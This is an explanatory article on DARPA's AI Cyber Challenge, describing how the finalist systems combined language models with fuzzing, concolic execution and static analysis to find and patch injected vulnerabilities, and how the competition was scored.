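# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: Systems That Combine Language Models with Fuzzing and Program Analysis

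## The competition and the techniques it brought together

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition for software that finds vulnerabilities in open-source programs, proves that they are real and repairs them, all without human help. Security researchers call such software a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Vulnerabilities are programming mistakes that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's server. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). All seven finalists combined large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with older tools that run or inspect programs mechanically.

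### From launch to final

The White House announced the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their models and expertise, and the Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, served as an adviser. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) set out a plan for up to 20 semifinalists and at most five finalists, with almost $20 million in prizes and $7 million for small businesses that wanted to compete. The competition grew beyond this plan when ARPA-H joined in March 2024 to help protect hospitals, some of which had been forced by ransomware attacks to turn patients away. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives the agency's contribution as $20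 million, for prizes and for putting the finished systems into use.

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking convention. DARPA (2024) reported that it ran nearly 40 systems on the same five software projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the build server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants in *SoK*, the first systematic study of the competition. The organizers had planted synthetic vulnerabilities in all five projects. Together, the systems found 22 of these and patched 15. They also found one real bug in SQLite. Seven teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems, on condition that they then publish them under an open-source licence.

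Three unscored rehearsals followed between April and June 2025. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the scored final began on 26 June. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, and the organizers then assessed the patches by hand. On 8 August DARPA awarded Team Atlanta first place and $4 million, Trail of Bits second place and $3 million, and Theori third place and $1.5 million. Together, the seven systems had found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities injected by the organizers, and they had patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

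### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had held an earlier contest between cyber reasoning systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which began in 2014. More than a hundred teams tried to qualify. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines spent more than eight hours attacking one another's programs and defending their own. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million. DARPA (2016) called the event the world's first all-machine hacking tournament.

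The programs were artificial. Contestants received them as binaries, which are compiled machine code without the source code, and they ran only on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had made for the contest. An ordinary operating system has hundreds of system calls, which programs use to request actions such as opening a file or starting a process. DECREE had seven, none of which could access a file. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016), from the group that then ran DEF CON's own hacking contest, adds that a program given the same input under the same starting conditions would repeat exactly the same instructions and memory accesses. An analysis tool could therefore replay any run. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), many members of Shellphish, the academic hacking team that came third, thought that DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest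 possible.

No entrant in the Cyber Grand Challenge had a language model that could read code. Entrants usually combined fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail, with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead down a chosen path. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes one fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines that exchanged inputs through a common store. Xandra, the runner-up in the final, paired the publicly available fuzzer AFL with its own engine, and GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* mentions at least three other teams that used AFL. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) classes the 2016 systems as rigid, highly engineered pipelines. That seems fair, although the rigidity suited an environment with only seven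 system calls.

AIxCC changed nearly all of these conditions. The systems worked on C and Java source code from software that people depend on, and each system worked alone on the organizers' projects instead of attacking its rivals. The scored repositories ranged from libexif, a photo-metadata library with about 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyser with about 4.9 million. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has fuzzed important open-source software continuously since 2016. They therefore already had much of what a fuzzer needs before any team started writing code.

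### How the techniques work, on one small example

Suppose a railway company publishes a small C library for reading electronic tickets. A ticket file starts with the four letters TKT2. The next byte gives the length of the passenger's name, and the name follows. The last four bytes hold a checksum, a number that the ticket machine computes from all the preceding bytes so that the library can detect damaged files. The library verifies the letters and the checksum, then copies the name into a 64-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, without checking the name's length. The length byte can hold any number up to 255, so a name longer than 64 bytes overruns the buffer and overwrites the memory after it.

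A library does not run by itself, so someone must write a harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes to one part of the software, here the function that reads tickets. This harness would take a few minutes to write, but one for software that needs elaborate set-up takes much longer. The harness also determines what a tool can test. If the library has a second function for refunds and no harness calls it, fuzzing will never test the refund code. In the AIxCC final, each repository had between one and 55 harnesses, and a vulnerability counted only if some input could reach it through a harness.

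The fuzzer generates the input bytes for the harness. It starts with seeds, such as one valid ticket, makes a small random change, like flipping a bit or repeating a block, and runs the harness on the result. During each run it records coverage, which is the set of program parts the input executed. It adds inputs that reach new code to its corpus, the collection of inputs it draws on for further changes, and discards most of the others. This process requires no knowledge of tickets and can run simple code thousands of times a second.

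Coverage-guided fuzzing does badly at exact values. If the library compares the four opening letters in one step, a ticket with three letters right earns no more coverage than a ticket with none right, and a random four-byte value matches once in 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes five days on average, even if the fuzzer changes only those four bytes. A valid seed or a dictionary of likely words removes this obstacle. The checksum is a harder obstacle, because changing one letter of the passenger's name makes the old checksum wrong, and the library then rejects the ticket before copying the name. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that fuzzers explore well where a wide range of values will work but stall at checks that accept only a few.

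In 2016, symbolic execution was the solution to checks that a fuzzer could not get past. The engine collects the conditions along a path through the program (the first four bytes equal TKT2, the last four equal the checksum of the others) and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them all. This works for a simple checksum. However, every branch that depends on unknown input splits the path in two, so 30 such branches in a row yield more than a billion paths, a problem called path explosion. Driller, which Stephens and colleagues built and Shellphish used, reduced the amount of symbolic execution needed by alternating it with fuzzing. It fuzzed until coverage stopped growing, used concolic execution (symbolic execution that follows the course of an actual run) to get past one hard check, then went back to fuzzing. On 126 programs from the Cyber Grand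 Challenge's qualifying round, it found as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team had found in the same time.

Suppose that a ticket with a 65-letter name does get through. The program may keep running, since the extra letter overwrites a neighbouring variable and does its damage later or never. Fuzzers detect crashes, so they would miss this error. Developers therefore compile the software with a sanitizer, a set of checks that makes such errors crash the program. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for C, marks the memory around each buffer as forbidden, halts the program at the first write there, and reports the line responsible. The ticket that caused the crash is then a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which anyone can run again to confirm the flaw. Each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error, and only in code that an input has executed. AddressSanitizer won't detect that a library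 prints the wrong seat number, for example, because that isn't a memory error.

Static analysis examines a program's source without running it. An analyser searches for sinks, which are places where attacker-controlled data would do harm, and works backwards to see whether such data can reach them unchecked. Our copying step is a sink, its length comes straight from the file, and no check stands in between. The analyser can flag it within seconds, without needing a seed or getting past a checksum. One drawback is false alarms. If the library also copies the name of the station, and a different function has already checked that length, many analysers will miss the connection and flag both places. The other basic drawback, according to Stephens and colleagues, is that a warning doesn't come with a ticket that demonstrates the fault.

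A language model produces text in response to text, and training on large amounts of code has made it useful for explaining what a function does and where it looks unsafe. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file, search the repository or start the harness. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. On our library, an agent might read the ticket function, identify the missing check, look up the checksum routine and write a short Python script that builds a ticket with a 200-letter name and a matching checksum. If the script stores the checksum bytes in the wrong order, the agent receives the library's rejection as text and can correct the script. In the final, six of the seven teams used models to create seeds, and Zhang and colleagues note that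 all six had the models write Python scripts rather than the inputs themselves. One likely advantage is that the computer does the arithmetic when it runs the script, so the model doesn't have to.

Agents have their own weaknesses. A model may report that a check is missing when it is there (hallucination), or find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next (nondeterminism). Each model call costs money, while another fuzzer run costs almost nothing. Models in 2025 also could not read 4.9 million lines of code at once, so systems had to select which code to show them. Zhang and colleagues, writing after much stronger models appeared in early 2026, still list hallucination and nondeterminism as limits of systems that rely on a model alone.

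These weaknesses suggest a division of labour. The agent uses the static analyser's warning to decide where to look. It can then write a mutator, a routine that changes the name and recomputes the checksum each time, so that the fuzzer can try millions of tickets that the library will accept. The sanitizer then establishes whether a suspected flaw is real, which a model's explanation cannot do, however confident it sounds. The final provides much of the evidence on whether the combination justifies its added complexity.

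Repair needs a different kind of check, because rerunning the PoV cannot by itself establish that a patch is semantically correct. A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. For the ticket library, that patch rejects any ticket whose name exceeds 64 bytes. If the PoV had a 70-letter name, an agent could instead enlarge the buffer to 128 bytes. The PoV would no longer crash the program and the library's tests would still pass, but a 129-letter name would still overrun the buffer.

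AIxCC packaged this work into challenge projects, each a real repository, usually with one or more injected vulnerabilities. In a full scan, the vulnerability could be anywhere in the code. In a delta scan, the system received a code change and had to find the vulnerability it introduced, such as one caused by deleting a length check. Some projects came with a SARIF report, a static-analysis warning in a standard file format, which the system had to judge valid or invalid. Systems could also submit a bundle to indicate that a PoV, a patch and a judgement on a report concerned the same vulnerability. Because the surrounding software was real, a system could also find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the organizers had not planted and the maintainers did not know about.

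### The seven systems

The finalists agreed more on which techniques to use than on how much to rely on each. The table lists the teams in finishing order and follows the account of Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the code that each team submitted. Their account is not fully independent, because several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and others to the teams behind FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse. They sent their description of the techniques to all seven teams, three of which had time to confirm it.

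| System | Team | Design philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta: Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH | Include any technique that contributes something unique; several independent bug-finders share seeds, and eight different agents write patches |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits, a New York security company | Experts break the work into fixed, well-defined steps; mid-priced models do only what conventional tools do poorly |
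| RoboDuck | Theori, AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea | Agents work with as much autonomy as possible, and everything revolves around a list of suspected bugs |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, an academic team led from Texas A&M University | A simple structure with 23 separate model-driven strategies, each a standalone script; a model wrote over 90% of the code |
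| Artiphishell | Shellphish, an academic hacking team with roots at UC Santa Barbara | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components on a purpose-built coordination platform |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug, an academic team | Simple, stable technology; conventional fuzzing and program analysis find the bugs, and models assist, e.g., by writing seeds |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse, an industry team | A task distributor written in Lisp coordinates fuzzing, analysis and patching, with several models working in parallel or as fallbacks |

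The teams differed mainly in how much of the search they gave to a model. BugBuster and Lacrosse obtained their PoVs only by fuzzing, including fuzzing from seeds written by a model. The other five also had agents construct PoVs directly, and *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) accordingly presents FuzzingBrain as a system powered by language models. Even so, every team ran many fuzzers in parallel and gave its models the crash reports when asking them for a patch.

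Of the seven systems, only Atlantis still included concolic execution, which teams had paired with fuzzing in 2016. Artiphishell did not use it, even though its team had fielded Driller. Four teams (Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish) used language models to write inputs for the hard checks where fuzzers get stuck.

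## The tasks, budgets and scoring rules

All seven systems received the same 48 scored challenge projects in the final. The organizers made them from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. Sixteen of the projects were full scans and 32 were delta scans. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition database, count 63 injected vulnerabilities in these projects, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, eight of which described a real flaw.

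The tasks imitated events in a project on GitHub, a website where developers keep and discuss code. A full scan corresponded to a new release, a delta scan to a change that the maintainers had accepted, and a SARIF report to an alert from a static analyser. In a delta scan, the mistake could be older than the change. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of a new configuration setting that switches on old, faulty code. Such a flaw counted because no input could reach it before the change.

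Each system had 12 hours for a full scan and 6 hours for a delta scan. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) lists longer limits for the second rehearsal, 24 and 8 hours. The organizers released the projects in seven batches, so a system often had to divide its machines among several projects.

For the scored round, each team could spend $85,000 on computers rented from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and $50,000 on language models. Together, the budgets allowed about $2,500 per project, counting five unscored ones, and no team spent all of either budget. Nothing a system submitted after exceeding either budget counted towards its score. When the round opened, DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own machines. The systems' internet access was limited to the competition server, approved commercial models and the files they needed to build the software.

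### How the organizers made the vulnerabilities

The organizers first listed open-source projects that matter to critical infrastructure and health care. They then worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add the important ones that OSS-Fuzz did not yet cover. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand and modelled them on old, published ones. A few were real flaws that they found during preparation or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

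The competition used newly written flaws, although reusing published vulnerabilities would have been less work. If a model was trained on public code and security advisories, its training data may include both a published flaw and its fix, so a system might find the flaw only through recall. This problem is called contamination. A newly written flaw can't be in the training data, even if the surrounding project is.

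Planting flaws in public code gives teams another shortcut, which is to compare the organizers' version with the original. DARPA banned such comparisons and kept the choice of projects secret until the round began. It also banned attempts to recognize the organizers' coding style, and models that worked as lookup tables from projects to vulnerabilities.

Some of the planted flaws were easier or less natural than real ones. At least three were backdoors marked with a "flag" string, as in a hacking contest, and a patch only had to delete them. Three C projects (Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd) held 21 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and ordinary fuzzing could find most of these. According to their notes, the organizers meant these projects to test patching and the recognition of duplicates, so the flaws didn't need to be hard to find. All five flaws in shadowsocks-libev were the same mistake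 at different places in one large function. The share of injected vulnerabilities that the systems found is therefore a poor estimate of the share they would find among flaws that years of fuzzing have missed.

The delta scans also gave the systems fairly large hints. Changes that contained an injected vulnerability were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, short enough for a 2025 language model to read at once. Changes without one ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

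Zhang and colleagues list no injected vulnerabilities for 12 of the 48 projects in their project-by-project tables, but put the number of such projects at eight in their text. Systems could score only on zero-days in those 12 projects, which included all three classed as health-care software in the tables.

Five further projects came without harnesses, and DARPA did not score them. A vulnerability counted only if an input reached it through a harness, so there was no agreed way to test a claim about these projects. DARPA treated them as voluntary research into whether a system could write a harness itself and gave no extra budget for them.

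### Why the published counts differ

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 injected vulnerabilities. An undated editor's note on DARPA's results page corrects this to 63. The systems' totals stayed the same, at 54 found and 43 patched, but the percentages rose:

| | Out of 70 (first announced) | Out of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

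The older percentages still appear in documents from the time of the award ceremony. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Andrew Carney presented as the competition's manager, gives 54 out of 70 and 43 out of 70. The corrected page also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that the systems identified, when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 that they identified.

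Carney also counts 53 challenges from 28 repositories, while Zhang and colleagues count 48 from 24. The counts agree if the five projects without harnesses are added to the 48. One of the five came from OpenSSL, which also supplied a scored project, so they add only four new repositories. Trail of Bits (2025) gives 48 challenges from 23 repositories, and it is unclear why its repository count is one lower.

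### The scoring formula

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual projects. For each project, DARPA calculated:

challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundle)

The four terms in brackets correspond to the four things that a system could submit.

| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
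| PoV | 2 | 1 | The crash can be reproduced |
| Patch | 6 | 3 | It fixes at least one vulnerability and passes the project's tests |
| Judgement on a SARIF report | 1 | 0.5 | The verdict is right |
| Bundle | up to 7 | up to 5 | Every link is right; otherwise the points are negative |

The value of each of the first three was multiplied by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so it fell linearly over time. For a SARIF report, the clock started when the organizers sent it.

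A bundle earned half the combined points of the PoV and the patch it linked. It earned another 1 point for correctly linking a SARIF report to a PoV, 2 for linking one to a patch, or 3 for linking one to both. A perfect and immediate response to a vulnerability was worth 12 points, or 16 if there was a report about it. A single wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the worst possible result, but under the official guide a wrong bundle's value excludes the points for the report, so the minimum is −4.

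The accuracy multiplier reduced the score of a system that submitted a lot of wrong answers. If r is the number of accurate submissions on a project divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together, then:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Zhang and colleagues report penalties of about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, which match this formula. DARPA's scoring guide gives the formula in the same form. The penalty is 0.01% at 90% accuracy and 41% at 20%.

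DARPA applied the multiplier to each project separately. Team Atlanta, in its account of the final, instead puts Theori's accuracy over the whole round into the formula and gets a loss of nearly 10%. The scoreboard in Carney's slides implies a loss of about 7%.

Some failures did not count as inaccurate. A second PoV for the same vulnerability had no effect on accuracy, though only the last one scored, so sending it late reduced its value. A patch that compiled but failed the project's tests earned nothing and cost nothing, because developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results. The submissions that lowered accuracy were:

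- PoVs that did not reproduce a crash
- patches that did not apply, did not compile or fixed no known vulnerability
- surplus patches for a vulnerability that another of the system's patches already fixed
- wrong or withdrawn verdicts on SARIF reports
- wrong or duplicate bundles.

After the deadline, DARPA pooled the PoVs for each vulnerability from every team and the organizers, and a patch also had to stop all of them. For example, an agent that only enlarged the ticket library's name buffer to 128 bytes would earn nothing if another team had submitted a ticket with a 200-letter name. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's PoVs could therefore lower its rivals' accuracy.

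DARPA also disallowed patches that removed the symptom by unreasonable means. For example, some C programs crash because they release the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but DARPA ruled this out because the program would then use more and more memory. Patches also could not alter the harness or the tests, or hide the error from the sanitizer.

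### A worked example

If a system submits a PoV and a patch for the same vulnerability six hours into a 12-hour full scan, half the time remains, so the time factor is 0.5 + 6 ÷ 24 = 0.75. The PoV earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, for a total of 6. If the system also links the two in a bundle, it earns half of that total again, or 3 points, which brings its score to 9.

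Suppose the system also submits patches for vulnerabilities that don't exist. If it submits three, half of its six submissions are accurate, and it loses about half a point. If it submits 12, only three of 15 are accurate, and its score drops below what the PoV and patch would have earned without the bundle.

The last row of the table shows a different mistake. The PoV and the patch are both good, but they concern different vulnerabilities, so the bundle linking them subtracts 3 points instead of adding 3.

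| Submitted with the PoV and patch | Accurate submissions | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 2 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Correct bundle | 3 of 3 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Correct bundle, 3 useless patches | 3 of 6 | 0.9375 | 8.44 |
| Correct bundle, 12 useless patches | 3 of 15 | 0.5904 | 5.31 |
| Wrong bundle | 2 of 3 | 0.9877 | 2.96 |

### What changed after the semifinal

The final corrected two faults in the semifinal, the first of which was in the rules for patches. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a vulnerability that it had proved with its own PoV, so a system that was good at repair but poor at discovery had little chance to show it. DARPA also tested each patch against only one PoV. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a PoV, and DARPA tested patches against the pooled PoVs of all the teams, which made the test harder to pass.

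The second fault was that the organizers had to do substantial engineering to prepare each repository for the semifinal, which used only five. For the final, they adopted OSS-Fuzz's standard format, which let them use 24 repositories and let each team build its system around one format.

DARPA also changed other rules between the semifinal and the final. Semifinal systems ran in a tightly restricted environment, whereas finalists set up their own machines on Azure. The semifinal accepted only crashes that a sanitizer had caused, and the final dropped this condition. The draft semifinal rules included a diversity multiplier, which DARPA (2023) described as a reward for handling many classes of vulnerability. The final's formula has no such multiplier and does not account for severity, so a crash that only stops a program earned as much as one that could let an attacker take control of it.

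### What the rules rewarded

The rules favoured patching vulnerabilities over finding them. A patch was worth three times as many points as a PoV, and a system that only found vulnerabilities could earn at most 2 of the 12 points available for each one. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) notes that DARPA had already weighted patching heavily in the draft semifinal rules so that teams would not concentrate on discovery alone.

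A correct submission in the last minute still earned half its points, so speed mattered less than getting an answer at all. Linking findings scored well if the system had high confidence in the link. Linking a PoV to the patch a system had written from it was usually safe, but guessing which vulnerability an outside report described was riskier.

DARPA intended the accuracy multiplier to stop systems from gaining by brute-force guessing. It does so when a system sends a very large number of submissions, but a moderate number of wrong guesses reduces the score only slightly. In the worked example, a system with 9 points would lose only 0.04 points for its first useless patch and no more than about 0.4 for any later one. A working patch would add at least 3 points before the multiplier, so even a one-in-eight chance of success would justify sending another patch. On a project where a system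 had scored nothing, a wrong patch lowered its score only if the system scored there later.

Seven useless patches for each good one would be a heavy burden on a maintainer, who has to read them all. The final scores partly reflect how willing each team was to guess.

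## Fuzzing with help from language models

OSS-Fuzz gave the finalists a default fuzzing set-up, so they worked on its weaknesses. It often starts from poor seeds, it keeps running after it has stopped making progress, and it can spend days on a check that a programmer would get past in minutes. Language models helped with all three problems, although several of the techniques below don't use one.

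Atlantis had three independent bug-finding modules. Atlantis-C recompiled C projects in several ways to make fuzzing faster or more precise. Atlantis-Java concentrated on dangerous calls in Java code. Atlantis-Multilang handled both languages, relied more on language models and left the organizers' build mostly unchanged. Team Atlanta deliberately made the modules different so that a fault in one would not stop the others.

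### Old corpora and new seeds

Five teams collected seeds before the competition, mainly from OSS-Fuzz and GitHub, and then had to match them to harnesses they had never seen. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori ranked seeds by their coverage, while Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug compared the harness's name and likely input format with their collections. Team Atlanta gathered seeds and test cases from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. For each project, a language model inferred the expected input type from the harness and chose the matching categories.

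No such collection would contain tickets for the railway library in the earlier example, so a system would have to create them, usually with a Python script written by a model. A script suits fuzzing because the system needs to call the model only once and can then run the script repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues' paper says all six teams with model-made seeds chose scripts, but its detailed table contradicts this by listing Lacrosse's model as writing the inputs directly.

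Atlantis's script writer, DeepGenerator, used several agents. One read the harness, followed the code it called and inferred the input format. In delta scans, another listed suspicious places in the code change and wrote a script aimed at them. A third looked at the coverage and error rate of existing scripts and proposed better ones. Ordinary software ran the scripts in a loop and passed the resulting seeds, hundreds of thousands at peak, to the fuzzers through shared memory.

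Kim and colleagues compared ten-minute fuzzing sessions with and without DeepGenerator's seeds on their own benchmark. Coverage rose by about 2,952% in the best case, but the typical gain was much smaller, with more than a fifth of the projects gaining over 40%. Competition tasks lasted at least six hours, so a fuzzer without these seeds might have caught up later on some projects.

### Grammars and dictionaries

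Random changes quickly make a structured input invalid. If a fuzzer deletes one bracket from an XML document, the parser rejects the document and the fuzzer never tests the code behind the parser. A grammar avoids this by describing the parts of a valid input and how they fit together, so the fuzzer can swap whole parts and still produce input the program accepts.

Three teams used models to work out such descriptions. Shellphish's models wrote grammars for Nautilus, an existing fuzzer that generates inputs from a grammar, and Theori's system used decoders written in Python. Team Atlanta invented a description language called Testlang. A Testlang description of a ticket would list four fixed letters, a length byte, a name of that length and a checksum. Atlantis-Multilang used Testlang descriptions to generate new inputs and change existing ones.

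A model can get the format wrong, for example by putting the checksum before the name. Team Atlanta therefore treated Testlang descriptions as hints. A wrong description wastes time on tickets that the library rejects, but it can't produce a false finding, because a PoV still has to crash the program.

A dictionary is simpler than a grammar. It lists strings likely to matter, such as TKT2, and the fuzzer inserts them into inputs. Many of these strings are in the source code or the compiled program, so ordinary tools can extract them, as Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse did. Atlantis instead asked a model which strings were relevant to a particular function and inserted them while fuzzing that function.

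### Running many fuzzers at once

Every team except the one behind FuzzingBrain had its parallel fuzzers exchange useful inputs. Four teams added other C fuzzers to the OSS-Fuzz defaults. Fuzzers differ in how they choose and change inputs, so one may get past a check that stops another. Once one fuzzer finds a ticket with a valid checksum, the others can start from it.

Atlantis-C preferred a custom fuzzer built with LibAFL, a toolkit for writing fuzzers, but it sometimes crashed. If it aborted more than ten times within 20 minutes, the system switched to AFL++, and then to libFuzzer if AFL++ also failed. Kim and colleagues describe libFuzzer as the slowest of the three but the most stable, partly because the organizers had designed and tested the projects with it.

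Sharing every input would overload the machines with near-copies, so Atlantis-C filtered the inputs. Its Ensembler component ran each new seed and kept only those that reached code no stored seed had reached. It sent these to the fuzzers and to Atlantis-Multilang. It also passed on any input that caused a crash.

Slow inputs made this filtering harder. In the final, an input could count as a PoV if it kept the program running for longer than a time limit, 25 seconds by default. Waiting that long for every slow seed would have held up thousands of others, so the Ensembler stopped each seed after one second and put the slow ones aside until it was otherwise idle. It also gave each batch half a second per seed, with a minimum of ten seconds, and discarded whatever it hadn't tested by then. This kept the fuzzers supplied, at the risk of throwing away an input that would have scored.

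### Noticing that a fuzzer is stuck

A fuzzer usually gains coverage quickly at first, but it may then run for hours without reaching new code. When a fuzzer had added no seed for two minutes, Atlantis-C treated it as possibly stuck. Atlantis-C then took a recent seed and recorded which functions the program called, which lines it executed and the values of variables in the deepest function it reached. A language model received this record and proposed changes to the seed. Kim and colleagues report that these changes reached new branches, but they give no figures for how often.

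To help in this way, a model needs coverage data it can use. A fuzzer normally records coverage as addresses in the compiled program, which a model can't interpret, so Atlantis-Multilang translated them into source line numbers.

Trail of Bits and Theori started from the code rather than from a stuck seed. Their systems picked functions where executed code bordered code that no input had reached, and asked a language model for an input that would reach it. Theori called its technique Branch Flipper because the input has to make a branch go the other way. Shellphish's system let the model choose which obstacles to work on.

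Sometimes the fuzzer makes progress that coverage doesn't show. Suppose the railway library crashes when a ticket lists 20 journeys. Tickets with 18 and 19 journeys run exactly the same lines of code, so the fuzzer doesn't keep the one with 19. A programmer can add an annotation to the source that makes the fuzzer treat a higher number of journeys as new. The research tool IJON introduced such annotations for people to write. Zhang and colleagues found that Shellphish was the only team to have a language model write them.

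### Three ways past a magic number

A magic number is a fixed value that a program expects at a certain place, such as the letters TKT2 at the start of a ticket. As the earlier example showed, a fuzzer that makes 10,000 blind guesses a second needs about five days for a four-byte value. Each further byte multiplies the time by 256. For an eight-byte value, the calculation is:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10,000 per second ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 58 million years.

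Parallel fuzzing doesn't solve this. Even with 10,000 machines, the average would be about 5,800 years.

Comparison feedback does solve this problem, because the fuzzer watches the comparison and keeps any input that gets one more byte right. Each additional byte then adds about 256 tries instead of multiplying the number of tries by 256, so four bytes take roughly 1,000 tries and eight take roughly 2,000. If the fuzzer doesn't know where the value belongs and changes random bytes in a 1,000-byte file, it needs about 1,000 times as many tries, which still takes only a few minutes.

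| Method at 10,000 runs a second | 4-byte value | 8-byte value |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing at the right place | 5 days | 58 million years |
| Byte-by-byte feedback at the right place | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Byte-by-byte feedback anywhere in a 1,000-byte file | 1.7 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Kim and colleagues point out that comparison feedback works when the program compares bytes taken almost directly from the input. If the program first decodes the bytes or computes a checksum from them, a small change to the input can completely change the compared value, and the fuzzer can no longer use a partial match to decide what to change next. The feedback also covers only one comparison at a time, so it helps little when several distant parts of the input must be correct together.

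A constraint solver gets past a magic number of almost any length in one step, because it works out the required bytes from the condition that failed. It can also handle several conditions together, but it can't realistically reverse a cryptographic hash, which is designed so that nobody can recover the input from the output.

A model that reads the source can sometimes avoid this calculation. In one Jenkins vulnerability that the organizers planted for the semifinal, the program hashed part of the request and compared the result with the hash of a phrase that appeared a few lines earlier in the source code. A nearly correct guess gives a fuzzer no useful feedback here, and a solver would have to reverse the hash, but a model only has to copy the phrase. If the source contained only the hash, the model would have to reverse it too.

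### Making concolic execution work on real software

Team Atlanta had to do a lot of work before concolic execution was usable in the competition. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a Java program that reads a byte with the value 42 and takes one branch if the byte is greater than 100 and another if it isn't. The engine stores the byte both as 42 and as an unknown, S. The run takes the second branch, so the engine then uses a solver to find a value with S > 100. The solver might return 120, which the engine writes into a new input that takes the first branch.

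On real software, the engine stops tracking unknowns when the program calls library functions that the engine has no descriptions for. SymCC, the existing tool that Team Atlanta adapted for C, had descriptions for only 30 functions in the C standard library. If a program received data through any other function, the engine treated that data as fixed and couldn't solve for it.

The team used a language model to fill these gaps before the competition and did not need one for this during the final. Its software ran a program on two different inputs and compared the conditions that the engine recorded. If a supposedly fixed number differed between the runs, the engine had probably lost track of an unknown. Repeating one of the inputs ruled out values that differ on every run, such as memory addresses. The model then wrote a description of the responsible function in Python, and the software repeated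 the comparison to check whether the problem was gone.

The team built a new engine for Java because the existing ones either supported only old versions of the language or failed on large programs. The new engine had to discard some information to finish in time. For example, a condition inside a loop can produce hundreds of thousands of near-identical constraints, so the engine kept only about five from each place in the code.

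Kim and colleagues tested the Java engine on Apache Commons Imaging, a library for reading image files. After an hour of ordinary fuzzing, the engine added about 9.5% to the branches covered. In one case it changed only the bytes that identified a table in a JPEG file. This brought the identifier into the allowed range and let the fuzzer reach a block of code it had never run.

### Steering towards suspicious code

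Ordinary fuzzing gives equal priority to all newly reached code. Directed fuzzing gives more time to inputs that come close to a chosen target, such as the changed lines in a delta scan. Atlantis-C's directed fuzzer, Bullseye, first measured how far each piece of code was from the target. It then favoured both inputs that came near the target and inputs that passed many landmarks spread across the program. Bullseye used the landmarks because a fuzzer that follows only the closest input can get stuck on a single route.

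The system could also disable harnesses that couldn't reach the change. Atlantis-C compiled each harness with the old and new code, using compiler settings that remove anything unused. If the two results were identical, the harness couldn't reach the change, and the system disabled it. More thorough analysis ran alongside the fuzzers because it could be slow, taking several hours on SQLite. Static analysis could also be wrong. On curl, it marked code as unreachable from a harness that could reach it.

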